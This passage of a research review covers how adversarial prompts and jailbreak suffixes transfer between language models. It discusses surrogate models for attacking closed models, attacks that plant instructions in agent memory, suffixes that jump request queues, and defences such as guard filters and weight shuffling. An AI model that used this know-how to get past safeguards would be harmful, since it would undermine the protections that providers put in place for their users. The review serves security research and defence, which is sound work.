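Real language models don't compute the same function, so the proof can't guarantee that any text will transfer between them. Two models may agree on most ordinary text and still respond differently to an optimised string, especially one selected for an unusual effect on one model. The patchy results for adversarial suffixes are consistent with this. The proof shows why text can transfer without common coordinates, but not how often it will.

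The calculation for vectors is also idealised. Real models may differ by more than a rotation, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller theory would have to consider differences in starting values and training order. A soft prompt also enters at the network's input and passes through many non-linear layers, whereas the vector in the proof enters just before a single linear readout. The 1.2% figure therefore shows how little would survive in a simple case where nothing aligned the two models, and is not a prediction for soft prompts.

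A more recent experiment found some transfer without conversion. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts of one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in images from 20 specialised datasets, then loaded them unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The newer model's average score on a 100-point scale rose from 9.9 to 10.7. The original model had scored 14.7 with the same prompts.

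The small average gain combines larger changes in both directions. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points on 13 datasets and fell by an average of 3.1 points on the other seven. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 13 of 20 datasets would improve about 13% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the prompts helped overall.

The vectors also beat English descriptions of the same prompts on 18 of the 20 datasets, averaging 11.6 against 9.3 (calculated differently from the 10.7 above). The reported gains imply that the newer model would have averaged about 10.8 with no added prompt, so the descriptions lowered its average score. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the descriptions were poor than that the vectors transferred well.

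If the effect is real, the two models may have partly aligned embedding spaces, since both belong to the Qwen family. The trained vectors also stayed close to the embedding of a space character, where training began, so they may have been fairly harmless in the newer model. Loading random vectors at a similar distance from that embedding would show how much of the change depended on the particular vectors that training produced.

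## Whether similar models respond to the same prompts

If two models process text in similar ways, a prompt that works on one should be more likely to work on the other. Gupta and colleagues proved that this doesn't require matching coordinates, but models can be alike in other ways. Two studies of many models seem to disagree about how much such similarity matters. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that the same attacks tend to work on models with similar activations. Chlenski and colleagues found that models often give the same answer for different reasons, and that prompts optimised for one model seldom help another.

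### Why models might share weaknesses

An older explanation of transfer comes from research on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with changes too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes exploit "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the right label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses them should fool both.

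To test this, the researchers altered each training image slightly until a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". A new model trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures did well on ordinary ones, so the alterations must have contained patterns typical of real cats. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks may work in other ways. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* notes that other researchers have linked transfer between image models to their complexity and the similarity of their gradients.

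Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, repeated the relabelling experiment with two kinds of alteration and ten classes of image. A model trained on alterations made for one image at a time reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary images. A model trained on universal alterations, where one pattern had to work on many images, reached 23.2%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The universal alterations also transferred less well to other classifiers, as the theory predicts for alterations that contain less of the shared signal. The result may not carry over to text, since Hofer and colleagues found that prompt injections optimised for many tasks transferred better than those optimised for one.

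Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One proposed cause is that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that suit all of them. Another is that larger models are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Among 78 image models, those that solved more test tasks had representations more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better also grouped captions in ways more similar to how image models grouped the matching pictures.

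If prompts transfer because models share a model of reality, transfer should increase as models become more capable, even if their training data differ. If prompts transfer because models learn brittle patterns, transfer should depend mainly on how much the training data overlap. Brittle patterns would also explain the transfer of nonsense prompts more easily, because an accurate model of the world doesn't obviously determine how to respond to a string of code fragments.

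### Comparing models by their neighbours

Activations from different models have different coordinates and often different lengths, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each model represents similarly. They gave two models the same inputs and, within each model, found every input's k nearest neighbours, meaning the k other inputs with the closest activations. The more of these neighbours the two models share, the more similar they are by this measure.

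Angell and colleagues used a version of this measure. Let G₁ be the set of all links from an input to one of its nearest neighbours in the first model, and G₂ the same for the second. Then

similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

which is the number of links the models share divided by the number of different links in either. Suppose there are four requests, for a bread recipe, a soup recipe, a poem and a song, and k is 1. In the first model, the two recipes are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the poem and the song. The second model is the same except that the song is closest to the soup recipe. The models share three links and have five different links between them, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. (Huh and colleagues instead average the share of neighbours in common, which would give 3/4.)

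Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless requests and 100 neighbours for each. They recorded activations at the last token before the reply, in a layer about 80% of the way through each model. Unrelated neighbours would give a score of about 0.005, and few pairs of models scored above 0.5, which means sharing two-thirds of their neighbours. The researchers chose this layer because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would with a layer chosen in advance.

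*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected several similarity measures for chance. Most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure, as measured by CKA, then disappeared, but the evidence for shared neighbours remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that the trend in CKA can survive the correction if researchers prepare the activations as Huh and colleagues did, so it is still unclear whether overall structure converges.

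Similarity scores also depend on the size of the test set. Huh and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, roughly the nearest 1%. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison on a much larger set, where agreeing on the ten nearest is a finer test, and found that the tendency of better language models to resemble image models was much weaker. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) also treats this dependence on sample size as a flaw of the measure. Angell and colleagues used 100 neighbours among 10,000 requests, again the nearest 1%, so their scores mostly reflect broad groupings of requests.

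Models can also agree on which items are neighbours without agreeing on the distances between them, a distinction that *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) emphasises. Distances could matter a great deal for attacks, because Ball and colleagues' push is a distance along the refusal direction. A suffix could push one model much further than another even if every item had the same neighbours in both.

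### Twenty models and 10,329 attacks

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and sampled ten responses to each input from every model, about two million in total. GPT-4o Mini scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave with the original request.

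An input's strength on the source model is its average score over the ten responses. It succeeds on the target model if any response there scores at least 0.5. Repeated sampling was important because nearly one in five inputs got both the lowest and the highest possible score within its ten responses. The rule for success is lenient, since an input that gets a harmful answer only 7% of the time has about an even chance of getting one at least once in ten attempts.

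The researchers then measured how well strength on the source predicted success on the target, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if four inputs have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on the source, and only the first and third succeed on the target, the successful input is stronger in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

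No highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high AUROC too. Similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for good prediction. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which fits the idea that capable models converge.

The relationship is based on 190 distinct pairs of models, not the 380 the paper counts, because the researchers averaged the AUROC over both directions and similarity is the same in both. These pairs are not independent, because each model appears in 19 of them. The tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters is based on just 15 pairs, since only six of the models are that large.

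### Other explanations for the pattern

The main experiment gave every model the same inputs instead of optimising prompts on a source model. Most of the 33 strategies are fixed methods such as role-play, persuasion or ciphers, though at least two use suffixes from earlier gradient searches. The "source" is just the model whose scores are used as the predictor. The results therefore show whether two models have the same weaknesses, but not whether prompts found by a search on one model work on the other. A search might exploit a weakness that only its source model has.

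The AUROC also measures ranking, not success rate. If 5,000 inputs work on the source and only the 100 that are strongest on the source work on the target, the AUROC is 1, although only 2% of the successful attacks transfer. A target on which nearly every attack succeeds could still have an AUROC of 0.5.

Two models can have a high AUROC without any special link between them. If some strategies are strong on almost every model and others on almost none, any model's scores will help predict any other's, which could explain the dissimilar pairs with a high AUROC. The published version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), reports that persona attacks transfer far more often than cipher attacks. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language attacks exploit what models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual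 models.

A simpler possibility is that a cipher works only on models that can decode it. Larger models can generally decode more ciphers, and models of similar ability may also have more similar activations. Similar ability could then produce part of the correlation between similarity and AUROC, even if similar activations didn't cause attacks to transfer.

Shared origins could also produce this relationship. Of the 190 pairs, 57 come from the same family, and models in a family often have similar training data, design and safety training, which would make both their activations and their weaknesses more alike. Checking whether the relationship holds among the 133 pairs from different families would help to rule this out, although those models may also have trained on much of the same web text. If overlapping training data did produce the relationship, that would support the account based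 on brittle patterns more than the platonic one.

### Training one model to imitate another

To test for causation, Angell and colleagues trained models to imitate other models' answers to harmless requests, then checked whether attacks transferred better to the imitated model. Zou and colleagues had proposed a similar test of their idea that suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was partly a copy of it.

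The researchers tried three pairs of models from different families. When Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the share of neighbours they had in common rose from 44% to 59%. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

Transfer also improved in all three pairs. In one test, the researchers took the fixed inputs that were strong on the imitating model and averaged their success on the imitated model. The imitated model did not change, so the same inputs would have worked on it before and after training. The average rose because training changed which inputs were strong on the imitating model, and the new selection better matched the imitated model's weaknesses.

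A second test is more directly relevant to optimised prompts because it used suffixes from a gradient search. Suffixes optimised on the imitating models worked better on the models they imitated than suffixes optimised on the imitating models' original versions. The researchers used the best version of each imitating model. If they chose it by how well its attacks transferred, the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

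The 2025 paper concludes that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer. The experiment is good evidence that imitation improves transfer, but imitation changes behaviour as well as activations. A model trained on another's answers may also pick up its style and its way of interpreting instructions. Either could make an attack work on both models, and the increase in shared neighbours could be a side effect. The abstract of the 2026 version uses "systematically increases" instead, but still describes transfer as a consequence of aligned representations.

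If similarity directly caused transfer, the two should rise together. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. This explanation is plausible, but it would also mean that their similarity score misses some of what affects transfer.

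Two further comparisons could separate the explanations. The first would have the source imitate a third model instead of the target. If transfer to the target improved just as much, resemblance to the target would not be the cause. The second would examine transfer in a case where a smaller Llama model imitated a larger one and their similarity hardly changed. If transfer improved anyway, imitation must be able to improve it without making the models much more similar.

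### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Chlenski and colleagues compared how models react to changes in their input, which is closer to the question of whether they respond to the same prompts. They gave 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. For each question, they calculated the model's log-odds:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

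A positive value favours "true", and a larger one means more confidence. The researchers then deleted one sentence of the input at a time and recorded the change, which they call the sentence's attribution:

attribution of sentence i = ℓ(full input) − ℓ(input without sentence i)

Suppose two models both give the same answer log-odds of 4. Deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the first model's log-odds to 1 but leaves the second's at 4, so the sentence's attribution is 3 for the first model and 0 for the second. With the full prompt, the models give the same answer with equal confidence, but only the first model's confidence depended on that sentence.

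For each of the 55 pairs of models, the researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a linear fit to the other's. The median r² was 0.718 for answers and 0.451 for attributions. Random variation between runs explains very little of why the median for attributions is below 1, since every pair could still have reached an r² of at least 0.913 despite it.

Part of the gap between answers and attributions arises because models tend to agree on the right answer. Most give high log-odds when it is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false", and this alone can produce a high r² for answers. Attributions are differences in log-odds, so this effect largely cancels out. The table gives the medians for different selections of questions.

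| Questions | Answers (r²) | Attributions (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The order reverses in the last two rows, though selecting questions that both models answered correctly also limits how much the log-odds can vary, which tends to lower r². The more stable result is that two models' attributions typically share about half of their variation. Deleting single words instead of sentences reduced this to 0.168.

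Pairs of models that agreed more on answers nearly always agreed more on attributions too, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This supports the general idea behind Angell and colleagues' work, since models that behaved similarly also responded more similarly to changes in their input.

Internal similarity was a less reliable guide. Among ten pairs drawn from only five open-weight models, four of them from the Qwen family, pairs with a higher CKA agreed more on answers but less on attributions. The open models' attention patterns were very similar, with a median r² of 0.904, yet one model's attention to a sentence barely predicted whether that sentence pushed another model towards "true" or "false". Chlenski and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the looser form of the platonic hypothesis, because models can have the same neighbours and still react in different directions.

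### Optimised system prompts on eleven models

The same study also changed the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The researchers ran GEPA separately on each of the 11 models and tested each optimised prompt on the other ten. The models had to decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither, on 400 problems from a set designed to be hard for language models.

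Borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, or about six problems out of 400. In the chess matrix, by contrast, most borrowed prompts raised accuracy slightly. The average drop alone isn't enough to calculate the retained gain.

Most borrowed prompts changed few answers. On average, a model gave the same answer as with its original prompt on 90.4% of the problems. If the roughly 38 changed answers were equally likely to help or hurt, accuracy would typically move by up to about 1.5 points by chance. Individual results in the matrix are therefore too noisy to identify which models are good sources of prompts.

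Chlenski and colleagues also tested whether a new prompt shifts two models' log-odds on the same problems. They gave all the models ten varied prompts from a search on GPT-4.1. The average r² between two models' shifts was only 0.092. Even models that behave very similarly under one prompt can react differently when it changes. With the original prompt, the log-odds of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had an r² of 0.838, but their shifts had an r² of 0.095.

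Some of this disagreement may come from the measurements. The hosted models return probabilities only for the most likely tokens, so 13.5% to 51.0% of the scores for possible answers were missing on this family of tests, depending on the model. The researchers filled the gaps with a low value. When a prompt has a small effect, these substituted values and ordinary noise could hide a real correlation.

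The new prompts made the models' answers more alike overall, raising the average r² from 0.385 to 0.480. But the figure was almost the same (0.479) when each model used its own optimised prompt, so the increase didn't depend on the models sharing a prompt. A clearer description of the task may have helped several models to answer in the intended way.

Another measure suggests that a borrowed prompt can make the target more like the source. For Qwen2.5-14B, the shift in log-odds under a borrowed prompt had an average correlation of 0.71 with the original difference in log-odds between the source and Qwen. However, both quantities subtract Qwen's original log-odds, and quantities that share a term tend to be correlated even if nothing else connects them. Repeating the calculation with a source model other than the one the prompt came from would show how much of the correlation is due to the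 shared term.

### Why both results can be right

The two studies optimised prompts for different purposes, one to get past models' refusals and the other to improve their accuracy. Safety-trained models all learn to refuse similar requests, so an attack has to overcome much the same behaviour in each. A prompt optimised for accuracy may correct mistakes that only its source model makes. Two similar models could therefore both be vulnerable to the same role-play attack but need different instructions on a reasoning test.

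The two studies also made comparisons at different levels of detail. Angell and colleagues' inputs range from very weak to very strong, so two models can agree on most of the ranking while disagreeing about inputs of similar strength. Chlenski and colleagues' system prompts were all reasonable instructions for the same task and left about nine in ten answers unchanged, so comparing their effects depends on much smaller differences.

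Models seem to match more on large effects than on small ones. Chlenski and colleagues compared which sentence in the passage most influenced Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o. On the third of questions where Qwen's answer relied most on a single sentence, the two models had the same top sentence 82% of the time. On the rest, they matched 47% of the time. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, since choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question identified the top sentence 63% of the time in the first group.

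This difference could matter for optimised prompts. Early in a search, a candidate may improve the score through a large effect that many models share. Later, the candidates have nearly equal scores, and the small differences between them are more likely to be specific to the source model. That would fit the drop in transfer that Zou and colleagues saw in the second half of a search.

A better test of the link between similarity and transfer would be to optimise prompts separately on many models and try each prompt on all the other models. Researchers could then check whether similarity predicts the retained gain after accounting for the models' families, their abilities and how easily each target responds to any prompt. Angell and colleagues' suffix experiment comes closest, but it covers only three pairs of models.

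## What transfer means for attacks on closed models

Keeping a model's parameters private stops attackers from computing the gradients that methods such as GCG need. Transfer lets an attacker run the search on an open-weight model as a surrogate, where nobody limits or watches the attempts, and then send only the finished prompt to the closed model.

How much transfer matters depends on the attacker's access to the target model. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. With white-box access, the attacker can read the target's parameters and activations. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries, but can use each reply to improve the next attempt. Transfer is optional in this case, but useful because it needs few queries. With no-box access, the attacker learns nothing from the target before the real attack, so any optimised prompt has to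 be transferred from another model.

A transferred attack succeeds only if the attacker has a suitable surrogate model, the prompt still works on the target model, and nothing else in the deployed system stops it. Researchers can study the first two conditions on open models, but they can rarely see what safeguards a company has put around a closed one.

### An early test on GPT-3

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) used a search algorithm to find short prompts that GPT-2 would complete with a toxic comment. They gave 100 of these prompts to GPT-3, a much larger model that outsiders could use only by sending queries. GPT-3 produced toxic text for 21 of them. Half of its responses began with the same token as GPT-2's, and four were identical.

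The researchers did not report how often GPT-3 produced toxic text after similar prompts that no search had chosen, so the result has no baseline. Some of the audit's prompts also lead naturally to their endings in ordinary English. One was "winners and", which GPT-2 completed with "losers", as almost any language model would. The test therefore gives little evidence of a hidden weakness shared by both models. It does suggest that failures found with little compute on a small open model are worth checking on a large closed one, which is useful to developers as well as attackers.

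### Choosing a surrogate

An attacker wants a surrogate that responds to prompts much as the target does. An unrelated open model may not be close enough. The prompt injections that Hofer and colleagues optimised on a small Qwen model worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5. Training a surrogate to imitate the target can help (see the previous section), but the attacker must first collect many of the target's answers.

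A smaller model from the same company as the target may be a better choice for optimising prompts. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks that plant an instruction in an AI agent's memory so that it takes effect in a later session. The researchers optimised prompts on GPT-5-mini and reused them unchanged on GPT-5. With a memory system that retrieves relevant passages from earlier sessions, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 70% on GPT-5. With another memory system, Mem0, they succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-5-mini and never on GPT-5. With two other systems, the success rate dropped from 60% to 35% and from 15% to 5%.

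Prompts therefore transferred between the same two models almost completely or not at all, depending on the software around the models. The researchers suggest that Mem0 needs the planted text in a more precise format, which would require tuning on the target. If so, the failed transfer doesn't show that GPT-5 would have resisted the instruction. GPT-5-mini is also a closed model, so these results show how an attacker could save money on queries, but not that an open model would have worked as well in its place.

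### Private models built on public ones

Choosing a surrogate is much easier when a company has fine-tuned its private model from a public one, because an attacker who knows which public model the company used can use the same one. Tan and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning each of eight public chat models on five sets of general, coding or maths tasks. They then ran GCG on each public model and tried the resulting prompts on its fine-tuned versions.

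The table compares these transferred attacks with attacks optimised directly on the fine-tuned models. The figures are success rates on 100 harmful requests, averaged over the five versions of each model. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Public model | Optimised on the fine-tuned model | Optimised on the public model | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 51% |
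| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 39% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 51% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 38% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 56% |

The fine-tuned models answered almost none of the harmful requests in their plain form, so the share retained is close to the retained gain. That share probably understates how well working attacks transfer, because a prompt counted as a success only if it worked on both the public and fine-tuned models, and the total included prompts that had already failed on the public one.

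A shared origin helped suffixes transfer. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna together worked on 40.2% of requests to the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B. For the fine-tuned versions of the other seven models, the rate ranged from 0.6% to 21.8%.

The risk may also be higher than GCG results suggest. A method that Tan and colleagues designed for this situation reached average success rates of 62.6% to 89.0%, higher than GCG achieved even when it ran directly on the private model. Its prompts often worked on more than 60% of requests even when they came from the wrong public model, so keeping a private model's origin secret would give only partial protection. Further safety training with RLHF lowered the success rates by 5 to 13 percentage points.

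Researchers trained a simple classifier on a public model's activations to test whether they can be used to predict which attacks will transfer. They used the results from several fine-tuned versions as training labels, then tested the classifier on a different version. For Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was about 75% or higher from roughly the 15th layer onwards. The prediction worked even when the test version was fine-tuned on maths and the others were not.

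This extends the work on the refusal direction, which mostly examined transfer between requests on one model. But the classifier's accuracy may be less impressive than it looks. According to the formal description, the classifier had to separate prompts that worked on both models from all the others, including prompts that had failed on the public model. Some of its accuracy could come from recognising those failures. A stricter test would use only prompts that succeeded on the public model.

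All the "private" models in this study were the researchers' own. Each had gone through one pass of fine-tuning on 8,000 to 80,000 examples, and none had the filters a commercial service might use. Varying the learning rate and the number of passes made little difference to the stronger attack, but it is unclear how well the results apply to commercial models.

### Defences that try to break the connection

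Tan and colleagues also propose a defence for companies that build on public models. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly shuffles some of the public model's internal units and rescales its attention weights. These changes cancel out, so the model's outputs stay the same. In tests on four families of models, the defence cut the stronger attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%, with no noticeable loss in ordinary performance. The best existing defence still left success rates of about 47–67%.

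The researchers' explanation, that the private model now has different internal representations from the public one, can't be complete. Gupta and colleagues' proof, covered earlier, implies that text should affect two models identically if they compute the same function, however different their internal coordinates. The secret changes should therefore offer no protection until fine-tuning begins. Perhaps the rescaled weights alter the course of fine-tuning, so that the private model ends up behaving less like the public one on unusual prompts. Testing the attack before and after fine-tuning would help to settle this.

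In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The adapter is meant to steer the attacker's search towards either a suffix that doesn't work or one containing marked tokens that let the defender recognise the attack.

Suffixes optimised on the original versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B never succeeded on the versions with adapters, while suffixes optimised on the adapted versions kept a limited effect on some of the originals. But in Tan and colleagues' tests, models with adapters trained for ordinary tasks were about as vulnerable as fully fine-tuned ones. What an adapter learns therefore seems to matter more than its presence, although the two studies used different attacks.

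In testing this defence, Du and colleagues count an attack as defeated if its suffix contains a marked token, even if the model gave a harmful response. By this measure, attacks optimised directly on the defended models succeeded about 1% of the time. (The abstract gives the rate as below 0.01%, apparently because it treats the fraction 0.01 as a percentage.) But the models gave harmful responses in 124 of 1,500 attempts, or about 8%, which is still far below the 53% without the defence.

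The zero result for suffixes from the original models is more convincing. Nothing in those searches favoured the marked tokens, so the suffixes probably did fail.

The adapters did little to protect other companies' models. Suffixes optimised on Llama-3-8B worked on an average of 15.0% of requests to three closed models, and suffixes optimised on the version with the adapter worked on 10.7%. Adapters on Qwen and Vicuna produced no such drop. An attacker can also choose a surrogate without the adapter.

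*AnchorRep* (2026) describes another defence against transfer, which reduced the success rate of one group of suffixes to 0%. However, that test measured transfer between requests on Mistral-7B rather than between models, and it used only eight target requests.

### Getting ahead in the queue

An attack can also target a component unrelated to refusal. A service that handles many requests at once can reduce the average wait by running those with short replies first. Reply lengths aren't known in advance, so some systems estimate them from the model's activations while it processes the prompt. In *Jumping the Line*, Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) optimised suffixes that make this estimate too low, so that a request gets higher priority than it should.

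The transfer test used 200 requests and a separately trained length predictor for each model. Suffixes optimised on Llama-3-8B lowered the predicted length on Mistral-7B by an average of 58.8%, compared with 74.8% for suffixes optimised on Mistral itself. The transferred suffixes therefore retained 79% of the effect. In the other direction, suffixes from Mistral lowered Llama's predicted length by only 25.2%.

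These suffixes transfer better than many refusal attacks, and safety training can't explain why. They may contain cues that both models associate with short answers. Mistral's actual replies did become shorter, but only by about 13%. Random suffixes of the same length would be a useful baseline, because any strange text at the end of a request might lower the estimate somewhat.

The practical advantage is less certain. Dai and colleagues measured how the transferred suffixes changed the predictions, but they didn't measure whether the requests finished sooner. In tests on their own server, requests with directly optimised suffixes finished up to 1.53 times as fast on average, but the answers often got worse. Llama-3-8B's answers to one set of requests beat the reference answers 84% of the time without a suffix and 23% with one.

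The operator can weaken the attack without changing the model. Rounding the predicted lengths up to multiples of 128 tokens reduced the average speed-up from 1.42 to 1.25 times. Setting a minimum prediction of 120 tokens reduced it from 1.43 to 1.20 times, but the attack then delayed 59% of other users' requests, up from 37%. An outsider usually can't tell whether a commercial service predicts lengths at all, let alone whether it uses such safeguards.

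### Filters outside the model

A prompt that transfers perfectly can still fail if a separate filter blocks the prompt before the model receives it or the response before the user sees it. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model released by Meta, as a judge in their study of suffixes, and the same kind of model can work as a filter.

Du and colleagues compared several filters on the same 1,500 attacks they used to test their adapters. The table shows the average success rates and the delay each filter added.

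| Filter | Checking prompts | Checking responses | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 53% | none |
| Llama Guard | 26% | 25% | 0.4 seconds |
| WildGuard | below 1% | 1% | 2.2–2.3 seconds |
| GuardReasoner | below 1% | 1% | 10.4–12.3 seconds |

These attacks were optimised on the models they targeted, not transferred from others. But a filter receives the same text wherever it was optimised, so the results are relevant to transferred attacks too. They suggest that the choice of filter can matter more than whether a suffix still works on another model. However, the searches did not target the filters, and attacks designed to get past both the filter and the model might do better. The comparison also doesn't show how often each filter blocked harmless requests.

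Filters that only look for strange text are easier to get past. One such filter used perplexity to detect unlikely text and cut the success rate of GCG suffixes on Vicuna from 71% to 9%. Attacks from AutoDAN, a different search method, succeeded 49% of the time with or without the filter. A perplexity filter also failed to stop any of the stronger attacks in Tan and colleagues' study, because the attack text looked natural enough to pass.

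### What a failed attack can reveal

If an attack works on a closed model, it has got past every barrier in place at that moment. A failure is much harder to interpret because, as Meade and colleagues warned, outsiders can't tell which hidden safeguards were involved. A simple formula shows the difficulty:

measured success rate = share of requests on which the prompt overcomes the model × share of those that also get past the filters

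Suppose a transferred prompt gets the model to comply with 40% of requests, but filters stop 95% of those attempts. The measured success rate is 2%. It would also be 2% if there were no filters and the prompt transferred poorly, getting the model to comply with only 2% of requests. The two cases may look the same from outside, but in the first, removing the filters would make the service much more dangerous.

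Results for GPT-3.5 show the same problem over time. The better Vicuna suffix from 2023 worked on about a third of requests, while Du and colleagues' suffixes from Vicuna-13B worked on only 2%. OpenAI may have changed the model or added a filter. But the studies used different search methods, requests and judges, so the decline can't be assigned to any one cause.

Small tests add further uncertainty. If a prompt fails on all 100 requests in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

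Comparing transferred attacks with attacks optimised directly on the target would help interpret their results. GPT-5, for example, also resisted most of Hofer and colleagues' direct attacks, so the failure of their transferred ones may be weak evidence about transfer. Finding out whether the model or its filters stopped an attack would require running the same prompts with the filters off, which normally only the company can do.

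### Transfer and direct attacks

Attackers who can query the target freely have less reason to rely on transfer. In Tan and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded on an average of 49.8% of requests when it optimised prompts on the fine-tuned model and 21.9% when it optimised them on the public one.

Transferred attacks can still work on some recent closed models. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports success rates of 46.67% on GPT-4.1 and 18.67% on GPT-5, where seven earlier methods all scored 0%.

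Transfer is also useful when direct queries cost too much. *Trojan Hippo Bench* says that optimising its prompts on GPT-5 would probably have produced more successful attacks, but that this was too expensive at the scale of the study. An attacker with a small budget would face the same limit.

Direct searches are also easier to notice because they can require many failed attempts, which a company could detect and use as grounds for closing the account. A transferred prompt may arrive with no such history. Limits on suspicious series of queries would then not catch it, and the model or its filters would have to stop it the first time anyone used it.
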